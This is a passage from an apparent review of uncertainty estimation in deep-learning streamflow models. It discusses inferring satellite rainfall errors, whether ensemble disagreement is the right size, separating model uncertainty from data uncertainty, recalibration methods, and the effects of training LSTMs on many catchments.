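Later flows can provide some evidence. In the example of the 25 mm reading, doubling the rainfall to 50 mm leaves 30 mm of water in the catchment after the storm, while raising the runoff fraction to 0.8 leaves only 5 mm. The next storm should produce more flow if the gauge reading was too low. Beven notes that the choice between adjusting the rainfall and adjusting the parameters affects how well a model predicts later storms, but that modellers lose much of this information when they judge the fit by a single overall score. Using this information also requires a model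 that describes stored water correctly, and that part of the model may itself be in doubt.

### Inferring satellite rainfall errors from streamflow

An independent rainfall record makes it possible to check whether the inferred errors are real. In the July 2026 preprint *Quantification of Data and Model Uncertainty for Deep Learning-based Streamflow Prediction*, Peng, Wright and colleagues did this for 17 US watersheds of 510 to 8,236 km². They used IMERG, a satellite rainfall product available within about four hours, and checked the results against AORC, a more accurate record based mainly on gauges and ground radar.

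For each satellite reading, their error model gives a probability distribution for the actual rainfall, including the chance that there was none. Four parameters describe how this distribution changes with the reading, and a fifth describes random errors in the flow record. Because the same five parameters apply to every hour in the record, the error model has much less freedom to mask faults in the streamflow model than it would with a separate multiplier for each storm.

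Peng and colleagues then alternated between two steps. They trained an LSTM to predict flow from weather data, including the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the current rainfall distribution. Then they held the LSTM fixed and adjusted the five error parameters to make its predictions fit the recorded flow better. They repeated both steps about four times. They alternated the steps to stop the network and the error model from compensating for each other, a problem they say seriously limited earlier attempts.

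Peng and colleagues first generated artificial flows for one watershed to test whether the method could recover known errors. It worked well when the flow record was perfect. With random flow errors of 1 or 3 percent, it still estimated the size of the flow errors fairly well, but its estimates of the rainfall errors were less accurate. At 5 percent, it had trouble with both. Peng and colleagues warn that the method may fail where flow records are poor, and errors in recorded flood flows are often larger than 5 percent. The method also assumes that flow errors are random, but real ones can be systematic. For the same watershed's real record, it estimated a flow error of only about 3 percent, which may be too low.

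With real flows, the inferred rainfall distributions generally resembled those that Peng and colleagues obtained by fitting the same error model directly to AORC. They were also usually closer to the AORC rainfall than the raw satellite readings were. The match was best in fairly humid natural watersheds of up to 2,000 km² with little snow. It was worst in two very dry watersheds, and groundwater, snowmelt and large drainage areas also made it worse. In all these cases, flow depends less directly on the watershed's average rainfall.

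The inferred distributions contained the AORC value less often as rainfall increased, particularly in dry watersheds, where the distributions could be less accurate than the raw satellite readings. Peng and colleagues suggest that dry watersheds had too few high flows to learn from. The method also tended to overestimate rainfall uncertainty in large watersheds and underestimate it in small ones.

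The flow predictions improved only marginally over those using the raw satellite data, mostly in small, dry or snowy watersheds. But the inferred rainfall errors were less reliable in very dry and snowy watersheds, among others. A better flow prediction therefore doesn't show that the method has found the right rainfall errors, since the adjustments may be compensating for something else.

Peng and colleagues also estimated uncertainty about the network. They used probability distributions for the parameters in the LSTM's final layer, and had the network output a distribution of flows to represent variation in the data. Using both gave better predictions than using either alone. Uncertainty about the parameters mattered more at low flows, and variation in the data at high flows. Unlike with the rainfall, they had no independent way to check this division, so faults in the rest of the network,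 or in its design, could easily be counted as variation in the data.

Their error model also depends only on the reading, so it can't identify which satellite readings are wrong. Storm multipliers vary from storm to storm, but a modeller can estimate them only after the river has responded. Before a flood arrives, a modeller can use either method to estimate how unreliable the rainfall data usually are, but not to tell whether today's reading is wrong.

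### When a network learns the errors in the data

Beven asks whether deep learning models predict flow so well partly because they learn consistent patterns in the data's errors. Suppose a gauge catches all the rain in summer but only half the snow in winter. A network given the temperature can learn to double the winter readings. A model that conserves water and takes the gauge readings as correct can't. The network therefore predicts flow better, and the benchmark method counts the difference as model error even though the gauge caused it.

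This is correct by the definition used so far, because a better model could remove the error using the same inputs. But a hydrologist testing her theory of the catchment could wrongly conclude that the theory is at fault, when the model may only need a correction for the gauge.

Gong and colleagues knew this and explicitly counted systematic data errors as part of the model's uncertainty. All three of their models underestimated the highest flows, and they thought the most likely reason was that the data understated heavy rain. Nearing and Gupta can reply that a full model always includes a hypothesis about its instruments, so the benchmark has correctly shown that something in the full model is wrong. However, the benchmark doesn't show whether the error is in the hypothesis about the catchment or the one about the gauge.

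A flexible network creates a different problem for the second approach, because it can learn to compensate for consistent errors in the rainfall data. If a satellite always reports half the rain, an LSTM can learn to predict flow just as well from the halved amount as from the true one, so correcting the rainfall wouldn't improve its predictions. This flexibility makes a network a good benchmark but a poor tool for finding consistent input errors. A model that has to balance water is better suited to finding them, as long as it correctly represents where the water goes. Peng and colleagues suggest combining a learned model of rainfall errors with a physical streamflow model for a similar reason. Their match with AORC suggests that compensation wasn't a serious problem in the small, humid watersheds, but they needed that better rainfall record to check.

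Beven gives priority to examining the data before running any model. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* presents a way to do this and applies it to a catchment in northern England, where inconsistent records for some storms can mislead calibration. The simplest check is to compare the water leaving a catchment with the recorded rainfall. This can reveal errors in storms like the one in January 2003, when more water left than the gauges had recorded. But if 50 mm falls, the gauge records 25 mm and the river delivers 20 mm, the ratio of outflow to recorded rain is 0.8, which is high but possible on wet ground. The storm could therefore pass the check even though half the rain is missing from the record.

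## What do tests show about disagreement and error?

An ensemble can pass one test that compares its disagreement with past errors and fail another. Suppose the spread on three days is 1, 2 and 3 mm and the errors are 10, 20 and 30 mm. The spread ranks the days correctly by error, so it shows which prediction is least reliable, but it is ten times too small as an error bar.

Neither test examines what caused the errors. To check whether the model part measures model error and the data part measures data error, a researcher has to change one cause at a time, for example by removing training records or adding noise to the inputs, and see whether only the matching part changes.

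### Ten networks on 269 catchments

Gallant and Wilson tested ranking and size by running their ten random-start networks on 877,729 daily flows from 2013 to 2022, none of which they had used to train or select the networks. The median NSE across catchments was 0.75, comparable to that of other regional models.

To test size, they calculated an under-dispersion factor for groups of days:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the errors}}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of the members}} \times \sqrt{(M+1)/M}}.$$

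The last term is the correction from the exchangeability condition that weather forecasters use. With ten members, it raises the spread by 5 percent. The factor is 1 if the recorded flow behaves like one more member. Gallant and Wilson subtract each group's average error first, so a constant bias doesn't affect the result.

The factor was 2.1 for the tenth of days with the lowest predicted flow and 4.3 for the tenth with the highest. The ratio of variances is the square of this factor, so the members' variance accounts for about 23 percent of the error variance in the lowest group and about 5 percent in the highest.

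Grouping days by recorded flow instead of predicted flow raises the figure for the highest tenth from 4.3 to 5.8. But a day is more likely to fall in that tenth if its flow was higher than predicted, so grouping by recorded flow selects for large errors. The average error in the highest tenth is 1.3 mm per day when grouping by recorded flow and 0.25 mm per day when grouping by predicted flow.

To study flows beyond the training record, they had to group by recorded flow again.

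| Recorded flow, compared with the catchment's 1980–2005 record | Catchment-days | Under-dispersion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 100,974 | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.4 |
| Above the previous maximum | 603 | 17.9 |

At a factor of 18, the members' variance accounts for about 0.3 percent of the error variance. The grouping probably inflates this factor, as it did in the top tenth, and nobody can know beforehand that a day belongs in the last row. The factor of 4.3 doesn't have this problem and is still large.

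The factors reflect data error as well as model error. The recorded errors have every cause, including faulty gauges and rating curves, but the ensemble has no component for data error. Even if the ensemble captured model error exactly, with a variance of 1, data error with a variance of 3.4 would raise the factor to 2.1. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the factor's growth than on its level.

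They argue that errors in the flow record, typically 10 to 20 percent at high flows, can't explain that growth by themselves. They don't calculate how much of the factor of 18 such errors could explain, but it might be a lot. For a flood of 40 mm, a 15 percent error in the flow record is 6 mm. If the members' standard deviation is 1 mm, that error is enough to produce a factor of about 6.

To test ranking, they removed days in order of spread, largest first, and measured how fast the error of the remaining predictions fell. They compared this with removing days in order of actual error, which is the best possible ranking. The table shows the remaining root mean squared error as a percentage of the original.

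| Days removed | By spread | By predicted flow | By actual error | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 35% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The area between the curve for spread and the best possible curve is 0.071, where 0 would be perfect. Gallant and Wilson call this near-oracle ranking. But ranking by predicted flow, which contains no information about disagreement, works almost as well because errors in millimetres tend to be larger in floods than at low flows. A forecaster who already knows that the ensemble predicts a flood learns only a little more from its spread.

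Pooling the catchments may also make the ranking look better, since part of the ranking could come from telling wet catchments from dry ones. Within single catchments, the same area ranged from 0.024 to 0.470, and only about a tenth of catchments did as well as the pooled figure. The factor exceeded 1 in all 269 catchments and was slightly larger where the ranking was better, so good ranking didn't mean the size was right either.

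In a conference abstract for *Deep Learning in Hydrology* (2026), a session at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting, Lazaro, Siegfried and Hunziker describe networks trained on catchments around the world and tested on 100 they had never seen. Predictions tended to have higher NSE in the catchments where the networks agreed more. The abstract gives no figure for the correlation, and it concerns in which catchments to trust the predictions, not on which days.

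Networks that predict a whole distribution can represent some of the uncertainty that the spread leaves out. In another abstract from the EGU session, Baste and colleagues compare such networks with an ordinary LSTM for Switzerland. The ordinary LSTM underestimated the highest 0.1 percent of flows more than 90 percent of the time, while the upper ranges of the predicted distributions included many more of the recorded flows. The distributions were well calibrated overall but less so at the extremes.

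### Graph networks that barely disagree

Adding a data part doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's uncertainty will be the right size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five graph neural networks on eight datasets. These networks make predictions about linked items, such as points on a road network or atoms in a molecule, and each layer combines an item's data with its neighbours'. For numerical outcomes, each network in an ensemble predicted a mean and a variance.

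The tests scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. It therefore penalises both inaccurate means and variances that are too large or too small. The worst result came from a road network, where the models had to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
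| Same distribution for every point | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant baseline, so its poor likelihood came from its uncertainty, which was low almost everywhere. The Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, did much better.

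On the other datasets, the ensembles usually beat the baseline but hardly improved on a single network. They gave the actual outcomes less than 1 percent more probability than a single network did when predicting categories, and typically about 5 percent more when predicting numbers. In well-known tests on images, the gain was roughly 20 percent. Vieira and colleagues then kept the ensemble's average prediction but dropped the model part of its variance, which comes from disagreement among the networks. The score barely changed on two of the three numerical datasets they examined this way, so the ensemble's small advantage came mainly from averaging the predictions and hardly at all from the disagreement.

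They call this "epistemic collapse". The members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function. The weights differed, since averaging them into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member.

A mathematical bound suggests why. Every member fits the training labels closely, so the members must nearly agree at the labelled points, which mathematicians call nodes. Combining neighbours' data also tends to make predictions change gradually from one node to the next, so there is little room for disagreement in between. If the members fit the labels exactly, their total variance over all nodes satisfies

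$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}(f(v)) \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

The energy of a set of predictions is the sum of the squared differences between predictions at linked nodes. $\rho$ is a cap on the members' average energy, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the labelled nodes constrain the others more tightly.

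For a single unlabelled node between two labelled ones, moving its prediction by $d$ from the smoothest fit adds $2d^2$ to the energy, so $\lambda = 2$. If the members exceed the minimum energy by at most 0.02 on average, their variance at that node is at most 0.01. With nine unlabelled nodes in a row, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.1, and the limit on their total variance rises to about 0.2.

The bound doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the true speed drops sharply between two sensors, the members can all make the same error by predicting a gradual change. The bound also depends on training producing smooth predictions, which the design of these networks encourages but doesn't ensure.

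A small model part is expected when most of the error is noise, so it isn't a fault in itself. Tests on cases unlike the training data give better evidence of a fault. Errors grew in those tests, but the ensemble's advantage in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3 percent. On the road network, the Bayesian version was about as accurate as the ensemble and had a far better likelihood, so using graph networks doesn't make the collapse unavoidable.

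### El Niño in a changing climate

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found a case where disagreement did respond to unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on simulations from a climate model, which let them test forecasts for a future climate against known outcomes. From three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds, each network predicted which of four equally common classes, from La Niña (cool) to El Niño (warm), the tropical Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months.

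Researchers trained one ensemble of 100 networks on the simulated years 1850–1949, another on 1850–2024 and a third on 1850–2098, then tested all three on separate simulations. For test years before 1950, networks within the ensembles trained on more years disagreed less with each other, as expected if disagreement reflects a lack of data. From about 2040, errors and disagreement rose together, and they rose most in the two ensembles that had not trained on those years.

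For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the data part of the estimated uncertainty fell slightly in the changed climate even though the errors grew. Someone who relied on this part, which comes from the individual members' uncertainty estimates, would have been misled into trusting these forecasts slightly more than before.

Disagreement still didn't measure how much worse the forecasts had become. Forecasts that started from La Niña deteriorated the most, but disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever the starting state. McAfee and Barnes explain that their measure, the model part of the label-wise variance split, equals the reduction in squared error from averaging, not the error that remains. They recommend using it to detect harmful changes in the inputs, not to predict the resulting errors.

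Some harmful changes leave the inputs as they were. A forest fire can change how much rain reaches a river without changing the rain, and networks that receive only weather data would then agree as much as before. Disagreement can also stay low when the inputs do change, as it did with the graph networks, so a modeller has to test her own type of network before relying on disagreement as a warning.

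### Do the two parts separate?

McAfee and Barnes could test separation partly because they knew that the climate had changed. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh made the first systematic comparison of methods for separating kinds of uncertainty, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. None of the methods they tried produced a pair of measures that each responded to only one source of uncertainty.

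Several later papers look at whether the two parts of uncertainty rise and fall together. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found that they usually did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in one Bayesian network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes this correlation to the standard formulas, which calculate both parts from the same predicted distribution.

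A correlation between the model part and the data part is only weak evidence that the separation failed, though. Violent storms may be both rare in the training data and hard for gauges to measure, so both parts would be high for them even if the separation were correct. In the El Niño forecasts, the same networks produced a moderate positive correlation a few months ahead and a negative one for longer forecasts.

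*Structural Separation* proposes training separate sets of parameters to estimate the model part and the data part. One set learns from prediction errors that a better model could avoid, and the other from lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this made the two parts much less correlated without hurting accuracy. The data part followed label ambiguity, while the model part was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data available. The approach needs an independent record of ambiguity, such as several people's labels for the same item. Hydrologists rarely have an equivalent because they can't repeat a storm.

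Another check is whether each part does better than the other on tasks that should, in theory, favour it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies this check to networks that outline objects in images. For instance, the data part should predict disagreement among human annotators better than the model part does. If it doesn't, the parts are entangled. But even if it does, the data part could still include a good deal of model error.

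Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid the circularity that troubles hydrologists by building 13 partly artificial datasets with known posteriors. A posterior is the set of beliefs someone should hold after seeing the training data. They can then compare each estimated part of the uncertainty with its true value under several competing definitions. Results on these datasets can't show whether a method would also work on a river, where gauge faults may not follow any distribution the datasets' designers thought of.

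### What does a model part of 1.18 percent show?

These difficulties matter when someone uses the split to decide what to do next. In *Overcoming 'Physics Shock' in Earth Observation*, Gebre, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained networks to map flood depth from satellite radar images and terrain data. They applied the variance split to five networks that differed only in their initial weights. The data part averaged 0.3335 and the model part averaged 0.0040, or 1.18 percent of the total.

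They infer that much more training data for the same terrain probably wouldn't improve the predictions significantly, and that the remedy is another source of information, such as optical images or a drone survey. That advice may be right, but it doesn't follow from the 1.18 percent figure.

The model part measures only how much the predictions vary with the initial weights, so it leaves out any mistake that all five networks share, such as taking a radar shadow for water. Its value implies that averaging many such networks would reduce a single network's expected squared error by only about 0.004. More training images could still correct shared mistakes.

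A mistake that the ensemble members share also raises the data part, as it did for the streamflow network that never learned the effect of wet ground. A large data part therefore can't show that the radar caused the error.

Gebre and colleagues checked the data part against actual errors. They grouped pixels by predicted variance and found that the average squared error rose almost in proportion to it, with a slope of 0.85. The data part is therefore useful for locating large errors. But if it predicts the full size of the errors, it includes any error that better training could remove. The wet-ground network would pass the same test, because its predicted variance matched its average squared error.

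Their accuracy figures also suggest room for improvement. They measured the overlap between predicted and actual flood areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The best design scored 0.63 when trained on the hand-labelled images, and 0.86 after they added a much larger set of roughly labelled images. This doesn't refute the inference, because the two scores may not come from the same test images and the split may describe the network after the extra training. But it does show why a direct test would be better. Training the same network on a quarter, half and all of the images would show whether its error was still falling.

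The root mean squared error in depth was 3.28 m, or a mean squared error of 10.8 m², while the average total variance the networks predicted was 0.34. If both figures use the same units and cover the same images, the squared error was about 32 times the predicted variance, and most of it appears in neither part of that variance.

### Recalibrating the uncertainty

When spread ranks errors well but is too large or too small, multiplying every spread by the same number can correct it on average, but this isn't enough for Gallant and Wilson's ensemble. Across all but the highest tenth of predicted flows, the typical error grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the spread doubled. Tripling every spread would make the error bars too wide at the lowest flows, where the spread needed to be multiplied by 2.1, and too narrow at the highest, where it needed to be multiplied by 4.3.

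Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on flow. It should probably use the measured factors rather than a fitted trend, because the factor stopped rising at the highest flows. It was 4.4 in the second-highest tenth and 4.3 in the highest.

Averaging can also make an ensemble too cautious. If the members are well calibrated and averaging makes the predictions more accurate, the averaged probabilities are less confident than they should be, because their entropy is never lower than the members' average entropy. McAfee and Barnes saw this in their forecasts for the next few months and corrected it by temperature scaling, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 70 and 30 percent become about 84 and 16 percent. The forecaster chooses the power that works best on past cases.

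Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, rescale the model part and the data part separately. For a prediction $\hat f$, with widths $a$ for the data part and $e$ for the model part, their interval is roughly

$$\hat f \pm (\gamma_1 a + \gamma_2 e).$$

They try thousands of ratios between $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_1$. For each ratio, they make the intervals just wide enough to contain, say, 95 percent of the outcomes in data not used for training. They then keep the ratio with the lowest loss, a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes.

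On 17 datasets, CLEAR combined a deep ensemble's disagreement with a separate estimate of data error. Its calibrated intervals were 29 percent narrower than those based on disagreement alone and 13 percent narrower than those based on the data error estimate alone. The main version of CLEAR uses other models. Its intervals were 28 percent narrower than those of a data-only method that estimated the range of outcomes directly, but only 3 percent narrower when the data-only method estimated the range of the prediction's errors, as CLEAR does. So most of the narrowing in that comparison came from a better estimate of data error, and adding the estimate of model error contributed little.

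Intervals that contain 90 percent of outcomes overall can still contain far fewer in the cases that matter. If floods make up a tenth of cases, the intervals could contain 95 percent of ordinary flows but only 45 percent of floods. Azizi and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions or infinitely wide intervals. In their simulations, intervals far from the training data were too narrow when they used the data part alone and too wide when they used the model part alone. Combining the two parts kept coverage close to the target throughout.

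Azizi and colleagues tested whether the two multipliers also show which source of uncertainty dominates, using house prices and changing one cause at a time. With only 2 of 80 facts about each house, the rescaled model part was 0.03 times the data part. This ratio rose to 7.7 with all 80 facts, and to 250 with all 80 but only a fifth of the training data. Both changes were in the right direction, but the 250 is not a reliable measurement because it depends on a ratio between the multipliers of 100, the highest value the search allowed.

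They caution that the ratio is meaningful only if both original estimates are reliable apart from their scale. The ratio is also hard to determine when the two parts are strongly correlated. Suppose the model part is always half the data part. Doubling the data part and ignoring the model part then gives the same intervals as doubling the model part and leaving the data part alone. The first version attributes all of the error to the data and the second attributes half of it to the model, but past errors can't show which is right.

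Recalibration, like any check against past errors, is little help with a flood larger than any in the data it uses. Errors in the flow record also affect the result.

Rescaling also cannot make a single bad input stand out, because a false reading of 20 mm produces the same spread as a true one. If such false readings were common in the past, recalibration will widen the intervals for every reading of 20 mm, including the correct ones.

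## What changes when a model is trained on many catchments?

A network trained on one river may have only a handful of large floods in its training data. Training it on hundreds of rivers adds many more floods, along with desert and snowy catchments and gauges of varying quality. The ensemble's members then agree more, because the varied records leave them less room to differ. They can also learn where and when the records tend to be poor, so known data error appears in the distributions they predict rather than in their disagreement. However, they also learn the same biases from the same records, and their disagreement can't reveal these shared biases.

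### More records leave less room to differ

Suppose each member fits a straight line to its own random sample of storms. Recorded flows scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If there are $n$ storms and their rainfall has mean $\bar x$ and variance $v$, the members' predictions for a storm of $x$ mm have a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{v}\right).$$

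One river has records of 100 storms, with a mean rainfall of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm, and $\sigma$ is 4 mm. For an 80 mm storm, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.4 mm. Adding 99 other rivers with 100 storms each raises the standard deviation of the rainfall to 20 mm, because some rivers are much wetter than others. The standard deviation of the members' predictions for the 80 mm storm then falls to about 0.13 mm.

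The members' agreement may be justified. If every river delivers 40 percent of its rain, they all predict about 32 mm from 80 mm of rain, which is correct on average. But suppose the first river delivers 50 percent because its soil is thin, and none of the inputs describes the soil. Members trained on that river alone scatter around the correct 40 mm. Members trained on all 100 rivers still predict about 32 mm, so they hardly disagree, yet all are about 8 mm too low. This is data error for a model that has to cover all the rivers, because an input is missing, but model error for a model of this river alone, because a better model could remove it with the same rainfall record.

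Hydrologists usually give networks trained on many catchments some fixed properties of each catchment, such as its soil and slope. This works only to the extent that those properties explain why the catchments behave differently.

The formula covers ensemble members trained on different samples. Jain and Bates found that random initialization can matter more than the training sample among neural networks. McAfee and Barnes saw disagreement from random initialization fall when they added training years, but none of the hydrological studies discussed here reports how it changes with the number of catchments.

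### One catchment against 531

In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) trained ten LSTMs on each of 531 US catchments separately, after choosing the network's size and training settings for that catchment. They trained ten more on all 531 together. They used records from 1999 to 2008 for training and from 1989 to 1999 for testing. The networks trained on all the catchments were more accurate overall. By contrast, two conventional hydrological models did better when hydrologists had calibrated them to one catchment at a time.

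The researchers also divided the catchments into random groups of different sizes and trained networks on each group. Median accuracy rose with the size of the group and was still rising at 531 catchments. Networks trained on groups of similar catchments were more accurate than those trained on random groups of about the same size, but less accurate than those trained on all 531. Yet Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 used models trained on individual catchments.

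The broadly trained networks were not the best in every catchment. The team used training and validation scores and catchment properties to try to predict where narrower training would do better, but found no reliable way to do it. Some rivers may therefore resemble the one with thin soil, and a forecaster can't easily tell which. The study measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the ten networks disagreed more in those catchments. The only spread it reports is how much the median score varied between networks, and ten networks can score equally well while predicting quite different flows on a given day.

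### Learning where the data are bad

In an earlier example, gauge noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm left a variance of 5 in the flow, even for the best model. For a standard deviation of 10 mm, the same calculation gives 12.5. A network trained only on catchments with the better gauge cannot learn the larger figure. If it also trains on mountain catchments with the noisier gauge, and elevation is among its inputs, it can learn to predict a variance of 5 in the lowlands and 12.5 in the mountains. All the ensemble members can learn this, so the gauge noise goes into the data part and need not cause disagreement among them.

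Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, trained LSTMs to predict whole distributions of flow for the same 531 catchments. The inputs included three weather datasets and fixed properties of each catchment, so the predicted uncertainty could vary with place and weather. The most reliable version, CMAL, builds each day's distribution from three simple curves whose weights change daily. Each curve has a sharp peak and can have a longer tail on one side. In one plotted example, the network used one curve mainly for low flows, another for falling flows and the third for rising flows and peaks, although it hadn't been programmed to separate them.

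They compared CMAL with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Repeating this for the same day gives different predictions, whose spread resembles the disagreement of an ensemble. To test calibration, they counted how often the recorded flow fell below the 10 percent mark of the predicted distribution, the 20 percent mark, and so on. With a reliable method, the flow falls below the 10 percent mark on 10 percent of days, and likewise for the other marks. Of the four methods they tried, CMAL came closest to this over ten test years, and dropout gave the worst uncertainty estimates. The range containing the middle 80 percent of the predictions was about a third narrower for dropout than for CMAL, and dropout underestimated the uncertainty at high flows.

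Klotz and colleagues call the comparison only partly fair, because CMAL estimates aleatoric uncertainty and dropout estimates a form of epistemic uncertainty. The result would be expected if most of the error that remains after broad training doesn't show up as disagreement. The data may not be the cause of that error, though, because CMAL learns its distributions from all of its errors, including avoidable ones. The study also can't show the effect of training on many catchments, because every network was trained on all of them. In a 2021 study of a single catchment by Althoff and colleagues, dropout gave wider and more reliable ranges than an ensemble. Klotz and colleagues leave open whether that result holds elsewhere.

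### How much do other catchments help?

*A data-centric perspective on the information needed for hydrological uncertainty predictions* (Auer, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether error records from other rivers improve the uncertainty estimate for one river. It used conformal prediction, which builds an interval around a model's prediction from the model's errors on earlier records outside its training data. In this version, a second network searches those records and gives the most weight to errors from situations most similar to today's. For a 90 percent interval, the method drops the lowest and highest 5 percent of the weighted errors and adds the remaining range to the prediction.

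One version searches only the past of the same catchment, and another searches all the catchments. The second version could learn to recognise each catchment and ignore the others, so the researchers also trained a version that had to estimate errors in one catchment using only the records of other catchments. The table shows how many flows the 90 percent intervals contained, with the intervals' average width in brackets. For the unseen catchments, neither the streamflow model nor the uncertainty method had any local flow records to learn from.

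| Source of the interval | Catchments with past records | Unseen catchments |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from the same catchment | 87.1% (1.44) | – |
| Errors from all catchments | 86.9% (1.61) | 83.0% (1.57) |
| Errors from all catchments, after training on other catchments' errors only | 92.1% (2.36) | 88.3% (2.27) |
| CMAL's predicted distribution | 89.6% (1.89) | 74.5% (1.91) |

For catchments with their own records, using errors from other catchments brought no overall benefit. Coverage improved only with the version trained across catchments, and its intervals were much wider. At high flows, however, the intervals from both versions that searched all the catchments contained more of the peaks than the local version's did, and this advantage grew as the researchers restricted the test to higher peaks. The researchers suggest that a single river's past contains too few floods to learn from.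 Some of the gain may come from width, since both versions also gave wider intervals on average. CMAL, which also learns from all the catchments, scored best at the peaks on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and missed flows.

The last row shows a limit to what a network can learn about errors from other catchments. In unseen catchments, CMAL's intervals were almost exactly as wide as before even though the errors were larger, so they missed about a quarter of the flows instead of a tenth. Ensemble disagreement might have given a warning here, as the abstract by Lazaro, Siegfried and Hunziker suggests, but Auer and colleagues measured only the intervals' coverage and width. Their method also can't separate model error from data error, because it collects past errors whatever their cause.

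Errors can also change over time. In one catchment, low flows rose over several years while the LSTM's predictions stayed much the same, so intervals based on old errors no longer fit. The inputs didn't reflect the change, so it would not have made the members of an ensemble disagree. Adding new errors to the collection of past errors once a year cut the average shortfall in coverage across the 531 catchments from 2.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

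### Limits that every member shares

Training on many catchments doesn't remove an error shared by all the records. If hydrologists everywhere extend their rating curves in a way that understates floods by 15 percent, every ensemble member learns to predict floods that are 15 percent too low. The test records contain the same error, so the members agree with each other and with the test records.

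Members also share a design. The LSTMs in the 2024 comparison calculate flow as a weighted sum of numbers $h_i$ that always lie between −1 and 1:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y \le b + \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Once training has set the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$, the prediction cannot exceed this ceiling, however large the storm. A network trained on a dry catchment may have a low ceiling because fitting its training data did not require a high one. Over the ten test years, more than 6,000 daily flows, about one in 300, exceeded the ceiling of the network trained on their own catchment. Only 10 exceeded the ceiling of a network trained on all 531 catchments.

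The ceiling can still be too low after broad training, and predictions may level off well before they reach it. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments. For 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of these catchments, they then replaced the rainfall with the amounts engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The table shows the results, in millimetres per day, for these networks and for others that had more units or were also trained on US catchments.

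| Training catchments | Units in the network | Highest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest flow predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 64 | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| Swiss | 256 | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| Swiss and US | 64 | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| Swiss and US | 256 | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Adding the US catchments raised both the ceiling and the highest prediction, although the networks in the last two rows also used fewer kinds of input. Even the largest broadly trained network never predicted much more than a third of the highest flow in its training records. The original five networks stayed at or below 60 mm even when given 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. Baste and colleagues attribute much of this limit to the network's gates, which let little of the extra rain from a one-day storm into the state. Training may also contribute, because only 66 days in the Swiss training records exceeded 73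 mm, and fitting them might have made predictions for ordinary days worse.

Networks that level off at similar flows can agree closely about a storm far beyond their range, even when their error is large. The Swiss study plots the variation among its five LSTMs for some of the storms but doesn't analyse it. It instead compares the LSTMs with a hybrid like δHBV, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of simple water-balance models. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39 percent more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTMs' predicted flow rose by only 6 percent, while the hybrid's rose by 51 percent. The hybrid's response is more plausible because hydrologists usually expect a larger share of the rain to run off as the ground fills up. The true flow is unknown because the storms are invented, but a forecaster who ran both kinds of model would see a disagreement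 that might not appear among five LSTMs.

### A stronger benchmark for the inputs

Training on many catchments more clearly helps estimate how much information the inputs contain about the flow. In Nearing and Gupta's method, a better benchmark gives a tighter bound on how much information is missing from the data. Suppose a network trained on 531 rivers captures 10 percentage points more of one river's entropy than a network trained on that river alone. The data must contain the information behind those 10 points, so the single-river network missed it because of model error.

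The comparison is fair as long as both networks receive the same weather data. The broadly trained network also receives the catchment's fixed properties, but these only help it apply what it has learned from other rivers. They don't change from day to day, so they can't help it distinguish flood days from dry days on the same river.

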